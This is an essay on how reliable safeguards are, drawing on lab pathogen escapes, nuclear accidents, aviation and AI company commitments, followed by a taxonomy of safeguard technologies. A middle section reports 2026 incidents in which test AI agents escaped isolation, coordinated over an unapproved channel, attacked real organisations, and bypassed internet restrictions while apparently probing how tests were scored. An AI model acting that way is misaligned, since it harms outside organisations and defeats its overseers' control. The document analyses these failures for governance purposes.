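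Outside such programmes, researchers must rely on published accounts. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) lists reports of 309 infections, eight deaths and 16 escapes. It attributes 69 per cent of the infections to mistakes in procedure. The United States had 238 of the infections, probably more because of how infections are reported than because of how safe American laboratories are. Nobody knows how many laboratories there were worldwide, so nobody can calculate a rate from these numbers.

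*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events, including attacks and weapons programmes as well as accidents, drawn from news reports, books, official records and journals. An earlier review of the medical literature had found only three of them. Manheim and Lewis think many more remain unknown, because workers who report accidents may be blamed and their laboratories may lose funding.

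The influenza outbreak of 1977 and 1978, which infected millions of people, is by far the largest event on the list. The virus was very similar to strains from around 1950, which suggests that it had been stored in a freezer since then. The outbreak may have come from a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial, but nobody has established which.

This event shows why the number of holders matters. Suppose it did come from a laboratory, and that 5,000 laboratories had worked with such viruses for fifty years without another failure of that size. The world would still have had a pandemic, even though one failure in 250,000 holder-years is better than the rate of 1 in 100,000 that ten holders would need.

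### Nuclear weapons

No nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident or without authorisation. The nine states that have nuclear weapons today, and South Africa, which used to have some, have held them for a combined total of roughly 500 years. From this record, observers can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of such an explosion is below about 1 in 170 per state per year. A rate of 1 in 200 would be consistent with the record, and it would give nine states a 99 per cent chance of at least one such explosion in a century.

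This count leaves out authorised use. The United States destroyed two cities within a month of testing its first atomic bomb, and its controls worked as its leaders intended.

Lesser failures have been much more common. The Pentagon lists 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons from 1950 to 1980, about one a year. These accidents include crashes, fires and lost bombs, and some scattered radioactive material.

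In *The limits of safety*, the political scientist Sagan looked for incidents that had come closer to disaster than officials admitted. He found near-accidents in formerly classified archives, including some that nobody outside the military had known about. His conference paper *Limits of safety* gave three reasons to expect more of them: complexity, tight coupling, and the people involved, whose own interests make them slow to learn from mistakes. Perrow had also blamed the first two for accidents.

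In one of Sagan's cases, a B-52 bomber carrying four thermonuclear bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. The Air Force kept a bomber near Thule to check on the radar station there, which was meant to warn of a Soviet attack. If commanders lost contact with the station, the crew could tell them whether an attack had destroyed it. But if the bomber had crashed into the station, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, as in a real attack, so the precaution against a false alarm could have caused one.

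Sagan did not produce a rate, and it would be hard to get one from his evidence because nobody knows how many near-accidents remain secret or how likely each was to become a disaster. Optimists can also say that the safeguards worked every time. But organisations that hide their near-accidents, even from themselves, lose their main opportunity to learn before a catastrophe.

### A treaty broken in secret

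In all these records, most holders were at least trying to avoid the harm. The Soviet Union instead expanded its biological weapons programme despite the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, came into force in 1975, and banned developing or possessing biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for administering the convention. Its programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

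In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk. Manheim and Lewis put the death toll at more than 100, though other estimates are lower. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president did not acknowledge the military's responsibility until 1992.

This government had decided to break the rules, so it was in violation for the whole period rather than having a small chance of violating them each year. For most of that time, outsiders counting confirmed violations would have found none. The convention has no inspectors, so even today nobody can say how many other states have secretly broken it.

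Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, argues that such agreements are valuable even when states violate them. Hardly any government now claims to have biological weapons, and scientists cannot openly work on them. He thinks the biological weapons treaty has probably made them much less important, although he accepts that nobody can know what would have happened without it. He says states agreed to the treaty without inspections because some powerful countries thought they had better weapons and so cared less whether others cheated.

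Trager's argument is convincing if the aim is to reduce the number of weapons programmes. It is less reassuring if a single programme is enough to cause the harm. More than 180 states have joined the convention, and almost all of them may have complied, but the only known large violator was also one of the most capable states.

### Why airlines learn faster

The best records come from fields where operators get frequent feedback, outsiders can see the harm, and somebody independent investigates it. Having few holders to supervise also helps.

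| Field | Feedback | Who notices a failure | Who investigates | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Tens of millions of flights a year | Almost everyone, after a crash | Usually an agency separate from the airline | Hundreds of airlines, but two main makers of large jets |
| Power reactors | Many small incidents, very few core melts | The public for large accidents, often only operators for small ones | National regulators, with little public data worldwide | Operators in about thirty countries |
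| Pathogen laboratories | Frequent exposures, few infections | Often only the person exposed | The laboratory itself, and sometimes a regulator | Thousands |
| Nuclear weapons | Exercises, false alarms and accidents | Often only the military | Mostly the military | Nine states |

Aviation is an exception in that it has many users. But when investigators find a fault in an aircraft, its manufacturer can correct it for every airline that flies the type. Having few manufacturers can therefore help almost as much as having few users, at least with design faults.

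Airlines also learn from near-accidents. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots, controllers and others can report dangerous mistakes. People who report promptly usually escape a penalty, as long as the mistake was unintentional and not criminal. Laboratory workers, by contrast, often have an incentive not to report mistakes. Reporting near-accidents is particularly valuable for technologies that could cause a catastrophe, because they may be the only failures anyone can learn from.

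Even in aviation, outside investigation needs constant support. AVweb reports that IATA is worried about late accident investigations, which hold up improvements.

Having few holders makes a technology easier to supervise only if the holders allow it. Nuclear weapons have the fewest holders in the table, but those holders are also the hardest to inspect.

### Whether AI companies keep their promises

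AI companies have accepted many of their safety rules voluntarily. In 2023, the White House obtained eight commitments from leading developers, including promises to test their systems and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. On average, they earned a little over half of the available points. OpenAI did best, with 83 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files needed to run a stolen copy of a system, averaging 17 per cent.

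The scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company could have excellent security and say nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. But outsiders have little reason to rely on a promise they can't check.

A simpler test is whether companies published the policies they had promised, although publishing a policy is much easier than following it when that becomes expensive. Sixteen developers agreed around the time of an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to produce policies for handling severe risks, and four more joined later. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had done so by March 2025, a month after the original deadline.

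Another difficulty is that a company can change its own safety commitments. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous system. In February 2026 it introduced a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which relies on published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

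Anthropic changed its promise openly, whereas the Soviet Union broke its promise in secret, and Anthropic can argue that pausing alone would only let less careful companies take the lead. But companies are most tempted to cut corners when competition is close, so a pledge that lapses under competition gives much less protection. If every leading company adopted the same exception, a close race could leave none of them obliged to pause. Any estimate of how reliable a voluntary rule is therefore has to include the chance that whoever made the rule will change it.

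### Test agents that broke into real systems

An AI *agent* is a system that can take actions, such as running programs and using websites, to complete a task. Developers test agents' hacking ability in computer environments meant to be isolated from the outside world. In 2026, several of these tests went wrong.

Between 11 and 13 July, someone attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

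METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody had told them to attack a real company, and METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

The attack is better treated as one failure with a shared cause, as Rose and Sweeting did with the three reactors at Fukushima. Counting it as 700 failures would be misleading because the agents were in the same test and in contact with one another, so what led one of them to attack could easily lead hundreds to do so. Unlike people, copies of an AI system provide very little protection by watching one another.

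Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One of the models had published harmful software that ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

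Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it did not start its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external tests of hacking ability and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI had started the large run, an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. The Associated Press connected the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had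 probed US government websites.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was permitted to do, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate per test because they do not know how many tests the companies ran without trouble. The rate per company is high, since at least two of the handful of leading developers lost control of test agents within a few months. More developers may have done so, because a company that has disclosed no incidents may not have looked for them.

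### Failure, or detection and correction?

These events can be read as evidence that the companies are behaving responsibly. They disclosed embarrassing mistakes within months, whereas the Soviet and Russian governments took thirteen years to admit the truth about Sverdlovsk. OpenAI gave up weeks of training and a planned product. The outside groups METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on the attack. Anthropic suspended work even though it had dropped its pledge to pause. Aviation became safer in a similar way, through many failures that people survived and studied.

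The controls also failed repeatedly. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Some of Anthropic's incidents went undisclosed for more than three months. OpenAI changed its procedures after the summer, but another agent got past its restrictions in September. The companies decided for themselves how long to pause and when it was safe to continue.

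Detection and correction are good evidence that the companies can recover from failures of this size, but not that such failures are rare. With a more dangerous system, recovery might not be possible. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents. That was soon enough to limit the damage from agents trying to understand a test score, but it might be far too late for agents spreading copies of themselves or attacking a power grid.

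Newer systems should exceed their permissions less often if the companies are learning as airlines did, but one early measurement suggests the opposite. The British government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's models entirely in simulation, with some of the company's protections switched off. GPT-6 Astra carried out an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Astra may have succeeded more often partly because it was more capable, and the protections might have stopped many of the attacks in real use. Still, the underlying behaviour had not become rarer, and OpenAI was relying more heavily on its other controls.

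AI development already has some of what made aviation safer. Developers can run enormous numbers of tests, and only a few companies can build the most capable systems. The main weakness is that outside investigation has depended largely on the companies' cooperation. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a responsible board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It goes further than the 2023 commitments by including an auditor, but the auditor would have much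 less influence than an air accident investigator if the company could dismiss the auditor or keep the findings private.

The day after the signing, an official of the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The commission can compel companies to hand over documents, so the investigation does not depend on their goodwill.

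## Kinds of safeguard technology, and when a safeguard adds danger

When people and institutions are not reliable enough to control a hazard, engineers can try to make safety depend less on them. Alvin Weinberg hoped to do this before he wrote of a "Faustian bargain" that relied heavily on institutions. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), he pointed out that solving a social problem usually means persuading many people to behave differently, while far fewer people have to agree before a country can build a reactor or a rocket. He proposed looking for "technological fixes", devices that would remove a social problem, or make it easier to solve, without anyone having to become wiser or kinder. One example came from the car safety campaigner Ralph Nader, who thought safer cars would reduce road deaths more quickly than teaching people to drive carefully.

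Weinberg's boldest example was the hydrogen bomb. He thought Edward Teller, the physicist who had championed it, might have come closest to a technological fix for war, because the desire to survive was now enough to make leaders avoid a large war. He conceded that the resulting peace was "terribly fragile".

He also conceded that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another. He thought technology would never replace social reform but could provide more time for it.

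### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandbrink and colleagues divide safeguards into three kinds in *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*.

*Safety technologies* reduce harm by modifying the dangerous technology. Carbon capture, for example, removes carbon dioxide from the exhaust of a fossil-fuel power station. Biologists can also build genetic safeguards into an engineered microbe to stop it multiplying where it shouldn't or passing its genes to other species. *Context matters* (Kallergi, Asin-Garcia and colleagues, 2020) mentions one method, which is to make the microbe dependent on a particular nutrient. The locks on nuclear weapons are safety technologies too.

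*Defensive technologies* reduce the risk from a dangerous technology without changing the technology itself. Quantum-safe encryption protects secrets from quantum computers without making those computers less powerful. A universal vaccine would protect people against a whole family of viruses, including strains engineered to be more dangerous.

*Substitute technologies* give similar benefits with less risk. For example, manufacturers replaced refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer with ones that did not. Sandberg gives the example of wildlife vaccines. Some scientists have proposed using a live virus to spread a vaccine from animal to animal. This would be cheap, but the virus might get out of control. A vaccine without a live virus could protect the same animals more safely.

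A substitute can bring its own dangers. Many of the new refrigerants are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down as well. People may also use a substitute more often because it is less harmful. *Beyond defensive technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions the idea that cyberattacks substitute for war because they are less provocative. But a government that would never bomb a foreign power station might hack one.

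Seat belts are harder to classify. Sandberg calls them defensive, along with airbags and crumple zones, because they do not change the basic technology of the car. But manufacturers build them into the car, which modifies it in the ordinary sense. Carbon capture does not change how a power station burns coal either, yet Sandberg counts it as a safety technology.

A better test is where the safeguard acts. Carbon capture stops the carbon dioxide before it leaves the power station, and good brakes can prevent a crash. A seat belt works only once the crash has begun, and it protects only the person wearing it. By this test seat belts are defensive, as Sandberg thought, though his reason is weak.

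For governance, it matters more who has to act. A safety technology works only if the holder of the dangerous technology installs it, and a careless holder may not bother, while a hostile one will refuse. The people at risk can often adopt a defensive technology themselves, whatever the holder wants. A substitute works if users prefer it, and they may well prefer it if they want only the benefit. It won't dissuade someone who wants the harm. For example, a terrorist looking for a contagious virus would have no interest in a non-spreading vaccine.

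### Safeguards that work without anyone's help

Trevor Kletz was a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI. After an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974, he argued that companies put too much effort into controlling large stocks of dangerous chemicals and too little into avoiding them. He titled a 1978 paper on the subject *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*. A company could use smaller quantities, choose a safer chemical, run the process at lower temperature and pressure, or simplify the plant so that operators were less likely to make mistakes.

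*Inherent safety* removes or shrinks the hazard itself. *Passive safety* leaves the hazard in place but contains it with something that needs no power or operator, such as a concrete wall around a tank. Both keep working when staff are tired, badly trained or absent. They can also help when nobody knows how likely an accident is, which may be why *Dealing with Technological Uncertainty* recommends using safety engineering as a guide for new technologies with unpredictable consequences.

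The pesticide plant at Bhopal in India had the other kind of protection. It stored large quantities of methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous chemical needed only as a step in making pesticide, and had a refrigeration unit to keep the chemical cool, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare tower to burn it. In December 1984 water got into a tank, and about 40 tonnes of gas escaped and killed thousands of people. Managers had shut down the refrigeration months earlier, the flare was out of service, and the scrubber could not neutralise so much gas. The plant would not have had 40 tonnes to release if it had used the chemical as fast as it made it.

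| Protection | Example | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Not storing a poisonous chemical | Choose the safer design and keep to it |
| Passive | Concrete around a reactor | Build it properly and leave it intact |
| Automatic | An airbag or a cooling pump | Maintain it and, if necessary, supply power |
| Operated by people | A seat belt or an access code | Use it correctly every time |

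The difference can be large even for a simple device. American regulators estimate that wearing a seat belt reduces a front-seat car occupant's risk of death by about 45 per cent, but in 1983 only about 14 per cent of Americans wore one. If wearers crashed as often as non-wearers, belts were preventing about 6 per cent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. States then began to require belt use, and usage rose to around 90 per cent, mostly because of laws, policing and habit. At that rate, belts would prevent about 40 per cent of deaths.

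Engineers had already tried to make seat belts work without anyone's cooperation. Many American cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers disliked this so much that Congress ended the requirement the same year, which shows that public opposition can end even a safeguard that leaves people no choice.

Weinberg saw how much sustained effort matters when he compared two methods of birth control. A woman has to remember the contraceptive pill every day, but she has to agree to an intra-uterine device only once. He thought early experience in India already showed the device's advantage. But the Indian programme soon ran into trouble, which showed that even a device people have to accept only once depends on follow-up care. Many women suffered bleeding or pain, clinics gave them little care afterwards, and demand fell.

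Inherent and passive safety also transfer responsibility from users to designers. *“Business as usual”?* describes this transfer in *safe-by-design*, an approach in biotechnology and nanotechnology in which researchers are meant to consider safety from the start of development. According to *The Food Warden*, a discussion of safe-by-design in synthetic biology, designers have to allow for dangers nobody has identified yet as well as known ones. They might add safety factors, as an engineer does by making a beam stronger than the calculations require.

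As with aircraft, a few designers are easier to supervise than millions of users. But a design mistake appears in every copy, and even careful users may be unable to correct it.

Inherently safe designs don't stop someone from deliberately choosing a more dangerous one. A chemical company can build a plant without large stocks of poison, but a terrorist group can still make poison. Inherent safety can replace much of the responsibility needed to prevent accidents, but much less of the responsibility needed to prevent attacks.

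For AI, Sandberg compares restricting what a system can do with controlling what it is motivated to do. Factories can fence off industrial robots, but that won't work for self-driving cars, which share the road with people. He thinks giving a highly capable system safe motivations is far more feasible than confining an unruly one. Safe motivations would be the nearest thing AI has to inherent safety. Confinement needs constant upkeep, as OpenAI and Anthropic discovered when their test agents broke into real companies. But nobody can measure an AI system's motives as directly as a chemical engineer can measure the amount of poison in a tank.

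### Conditions for a successful technical fix

Sandberg takes three conditions from the policy researcher Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson, who published them in 2008. A technical fix is likely to work if:

- the technology itself largely embodies the cause and effect that connect the problem to its solution
- people can judge the results by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria
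- the research improves a standardised technical core that already exists

The smallpox vaccine met all three. It acted directly on the problem, because an immune person could not catch the disease or pass it on. Doctors could judge its success by counting cases. The core had existed since Edward Jenner's experiments in 1796, and later researchers improved it with a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat and an easy-to-use forked needle. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. Thousands of health workers still had to find cases and vaccinate the people around them, but they did not have to change how those people lived.

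President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan announced in 1983 to shield the United States from long-range missiles, met none of them. Its success depended on the Soviet response, which could include building more missiles or adding decoys. Nobody could test it against a full attack, and experts disagreed about how many warheads it could miss and still be worth having. Some of the most ambitious proposals used lasers and particle beams that did not exist in usable form. In 1987 an American Physical Society panel concluded that it would take at least another decade of research to find out whether such weapons could work. The programme ended in 1993 after costing about $30 billion.

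The third condition also helps explain one of Weinberg's failed predictions. He had little doubt that within ten to twenty years huge nuclear plants would turn seawater into fresh water on dry coasts around the world. The plants would have acted directly on water shortages, and anyone could have measured the cost of the water. But the plan relied on extremely cheap power from reactors that nobody had yet built. Desalination did become common, but mostly without nuclear power.

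Even a safeguard that works as intended can make the world more dangerous, because other people respond to it.

### Missile shields and second-strike forces

Nielsen collects examples of technologies that some well-informed people confidently call defensive and others confidently call offensive. Missile shields are one example. Many analysts thought Reagan's shield would make the United States more likely to attack first, because it would have less to fear from retaliation.

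Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one of them builds a shield that stops 90 per cent of incoming missiles. If the other country fires all its missiles first, 100 get through and destroy the shielded country. But if the shielded country attacks first and destroys 90 per cent of the other country's missiles on the ground, the other country can fire only 100 in return, and ten get through. An imperfect shield therefore helps a country more when it attacks first than when it is attacked. The other country knows this, so it has a reason to build more missiles, or to fire early in a crisis.

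The United States and the Soviet Union accepted much of this reasoning in 1972, when they signed a treaty strictly limiting their missile defences. Weinberg had argued the opposite about civil defence. He thought shelters would make war less likely by reducing what an irresponsible leader could gain from a surprise attack. His argument is plausible if both sides have shelters and neither is considering an attack. If only one side has them, they raise the same worry as a missile shield.

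According to *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, most research on war suggests that technologies don't inherently favour attack or defence. Their effect depends mainly on strategy and politics. For example, a shield that could stop only a single missile launched by mistake could reduce risk without threatening a large arsenal, but it might seem threatening to a country with only ten missiles. The post still describes some defensive work on AI and biotechnology as very promising, partly because these fields differ from conventional war.

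*Second-strike forces*, nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate, have the reverse problem. They are built to destroy cities, but their purpose may be to deter attack. Nielsen thinks whether they are a safeguard depends on details such as the owner's policies and how easily it could use the weapons to strike first. Early submarine missiles, for example, could hit cities but were too inaccurate to destroy protected missile silos, so they were of little use in a surprise attack on an enemy's weapons. Later ones are accurate enough to destroy silos too.

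### Vaccines and surveillance

Nielsen thinks vaccines are defensive overall, but a country could secretly vaccinate its own people and then release the disease, or withhold a vaccine from a group it wanted to harm. He mentions accounts of invaders who deliberately spread smallpox among native populations, relying on their own immunity. The danger arises when only one side has the vaccine, so publishing the recipe and sharing the doses removes most of it.

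In a 2002 paper that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom takes a different view of unequal possession. He considered a development neutral if it helps attack and defence equally, but an advantage if it also comes from countries "we identify as responsible". This is reassuring only to people who trust the "we", because a rival government would make the same exception for itself.

In the same paper, Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing because they reduce many kinds of risk. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also suggests that surveillance may prevent harm if many people have access to advanced AI, and it raises the question of how to design surveillance systems with as little potential for abuse as possible. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk unless someone deliberately designs it not to.

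Nielsen concludes that independent people with varied views should judge whether a technology reduces risk, and keep checking. He thinks some current cases are clear, including safer aircraft and flame-retardant building materials. Asbestos is an exception among the latter. Builders used it for decades because it resisted fire, and its fibres have killed large numbers of people.

### Asteroid deflection

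In *Dangers of Asteroid Deflection* (1994), the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued that a safeguard against asteroids could itself be dangerous, because a country that could push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth could also push a harmless one onto such a course. Far more asteroids pass near Earth than hit it, so there would be many more chances to misuse the technology than to protect Earth with it. They thought it unwise to build deflection technology before anyone had found an asteroid that required it.

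*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses an estimate of about 1 in a million per century, or 1 in 100 million per year, for the chance of an asteroid causing an *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or something comparably permanent. If the yearly chance of a permanent deflection system causing such a catastrophe through misuse were higher than that, the system would add more existential risk than it could remove. No institution has a long enough record to rule this out.

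One good reply to Sagan and Ostro is that an asteroid is a very poor weapon. The attacker might have to wait years for the impact, could easily miss, and would probably give other countries time to notice and push the asteroid away. Any country able to redirect one probably has quicker ways to destroy its enemies. Another good reply is that deflection could save a city from a smaller asteroid, and smaller asteroids are much more common than the ones that could end civilisation.

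Still, the objection is a strong reason to start with telescopes. Astronomers have found the great majority of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, and none of them is on course to hit Earth in the next century. Finding them has reduced the uncertainty without anyone having to deflect an asteroid. In 2022 NASA tested deflection by crashing a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened the time each orbit takes by about half an hour. The test showed that the method can work, and it did not require NASA to keep a fleet of such spacecraft ready for launch.

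### Taking more risks when protected

A safeguard may also backfire because people who feel protected take more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car-safety rules had saved no lives overall. He thought the rules had saved some people inside cars, but that drivers had responded to the extra protection by driving more dangerously and killing more pedestrians.

Later research on seat belts was more encouraging. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts reduced deaths in the United States, though by less than the government had claimed. They found no significant evidence that belts made drivers more dangerous to people outside the car.

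Some risk compensation can occur without cancelling a safeguard's benefit. If a seat belt saves 45 per cent of wearers who would otherwise die in a crash, crashes would have to increase by more than 80 per cent before wearers were worse off. But the belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so any increase in crashes leaves them worse off. *Thinking Out Loud*, a note on the Summer of Protocols forum, gives the example of large SUVs, which transfer risk to people in smaller cars. It suggests that a country with strong defences might similarly develop technology more aggressively than it would if it were exposed to the consequences. Compensation is therefore most worrying when the extra risks fall on people other than those who take them.

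### Making a dangerous technology easier to adopt

A safeguard can also increase the number of countries or groups that hold a dangerous technology. If it halves the risk from each holder but triples the number of holders, the total risk rises by about half. The locks on nuclear weapons may have had some of this effect, because they made it politically easier for the United States to keep its weapons with allied forces in Europe.

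Wider adoption is not necessarily bad. Far more people fly now than in the 1970s, but fewer die in crashes because flying has become safer faster than it has grown. Safer nuclear reactors could also save lives if they replaced coal.

The worst case is a safeguard that reassures people more than it protects them. Tobacco companies sold "light" cigarettes to smokers who were worried about their health, some of whom might otherwise have quit. These smokers tended to inhale more deeply or smoke more, and the cigarettes were no safer than regular ones.

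Training from human feedback is a less clear-cut example from AI. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems do what people want, but it also made chatbots much more useful, which helped turn them into a large industry. Whether this was good for safety depends on whether the same methods keep working on more capable systems.

### The doomed rock climber

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne go further and argue that safety measures for AI may themselves be dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before she fell, but it would not prevent the fall. Refusing it would therefore be kinder, because she would fall from lower down and only break a few bones.

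Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

A "failure" here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The argument does not apply to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous over time.

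*Optimists* reject the argument's first premise and expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. *Mitigators* accept that failures will happen but want to limit the damage. *Holists* think the argument is too narrow because it covers only the first failure, leaving out everything else, including what people would learn from that failure and the benefits of AI in the meantime.

Cappelen and colleagues give similar answers to all three. Safety depends on bottlenecks, such as programmers and regulators, whose reliability is limited. It also requires precision, whereas almost any careless use of great power can cause harm, so near-perfect safety becomes increasingly hard to achieve. Even if AI helped with safety, and protection and danger grew equally fast on average, there would be periods when danger was ahead. The later such a period came, the more harm it could do.

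Much depends on the first premise. If the yearly chance of failure stays at 1 per cent, failure is practically certain eventually. But if it starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the chance of a failure ever happening is only about 2 per cent. A safety measure can then be worth having even if it makes any failure much worse. Suppose that without the measure a failure is certain and would kill 10,000 people, while with it a failure would kill 100,000 but has only a 5 per cent chance of ever happening. The measure cuts expected deaths from 10,000 to 5,000.

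Cappelen and colleagues would reply that human bottlenecks prevent the chance from falling indefinitely. They may be right about safeguards that need constant human attention, but their case is weaker for inherent safety, which needs much less.

The comparison with the climber also holds only if the first failure ends the climb. After the break-ins of 2026, AI companies paused some of their work but did not give up developing more powerful systems. Those incidents killed nobody, and a disaster with 10,000 deaths might have a much greater effect. But if development continued even after that, refusing to add safety measures would mean suffering both the small disaster and the large one. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a related case in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town and then a city. They agree that it would be wrong to let the village die just to make the first attack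 smaller. But they reply that nobody can be certain the later AI disasters will happen, and that an early one might make them less likely.

They concede that mitigation might let a climber go higher and still be safer. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would help her climb and give her something to grab to slow a fall. For AI, this favours measures that both make a failure less likely and limit the harm if one happens. It counts against measures that only hide small failures, because developers would then continue with a more powerful system without any warning.

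Cappelen and colleagues also argue that if AI seems safe, it will attract more money and become dangerous sooner. This is the adoption argument again, and it needs fewer assumptions than any other part of their case. It requires only that confidence grows faster than safety, not that failure is certain.

### Superintelligence as a safeguard

Bostrom argued in 2002 that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that having it early would help with other dangers. It could advise on policy and speed up defences against nanotechnology, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. If one dangerous technology can protect against another but not vice versa, that is a reason to want the protective one first.

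The argument relies on a distinction between state risks and step risks, which Bostrom later made explicit in *Superintelligence*. A state risk, such as nuclear war, adds up for as long as the world remains in a vulnerable condition. A step risk comes from passing through a particular event. If creating the first superintelligence is such an event, and a safe superintelligence could then remove the state risks, each year of delay adds a year of exposure to them. But it also gives researchers more time to make the event safer.

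To quantify this trade-off, McAleese guesses that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research reduces this by about one percentage point. Natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes carry a total risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 per cent per year. If they were the only other danger, delaying superintelligence by a year would remove about 10,000 times as much risk as it added.

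Other human technologies are more dangerous. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at about 1 in 30 over the next century, or roughly 0.03 per cent per year. Waiting would still be better on McAleese's two figures, but both are guesses. If safety research made only a thirtieth of the progress he assumed, waiting would remove about as much risk as it added from pandemics, and counting other risks would favour speed.

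It is also uncertain whether the risk from superintelligence is one-off. McAleese assumes that a safe superintelligence would be powerful enough to eliminate all further risks. Sandberg thinks there may be some that even a superintelligence could not handle. He points out that humans are superintelligent compared with most animals but are often surprised by the results of their own inventions. Nielsen notes that making one AI system respect human values does not mean an enemy's system will respect them. If several states or companies can build superintelligence, each new system brings another chance of failure.

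Nielsen's main objection to Bostrom is that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. It would make the situation worse if it advanced dangerous nanotechnology faster than the defences against it. He also wonders whether people simply classify technologies by what they currently fear. In 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and few about superintelligence, and by 2024 the reverse was true. Even so, he has gradually come to think it at least plausible that humanity will need superintelligence to develop its safeguards, which unsettles him.

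## What it means for a safeguard to arrive first

A safeguard that adds no danger of its own can still come too late. People tend to date a safeguard from its invention, but an invention protects nobody by itself. Most safeguards have to go through six stages, which can overlap:

1. *Conceived*: someone has worked out how it could reduce the risk.
2. *Shown to work*: it has survived serious tests, including attempts to defeat it.
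3. *Standardised*: makers and users have agreed on a version, so that products work together and inspectors know what to look for.
4. *Produced*: people who need it can get it.
5. *Deployed widely*: enough of the people or systems at risk have it.
6. *Maintained*: it keeps working as equipment ages, staff leave and attackers adapt.

A safeguard arrives at the fifth stage. The amount of deployment it needs depends on the hazard. Vaccination can stop an epidemic before everyone has had the vaccine, because too few people are left for the virus to infect. Encryption has no such threshold, since an unprotected message stays readable however well other people protect theirs.

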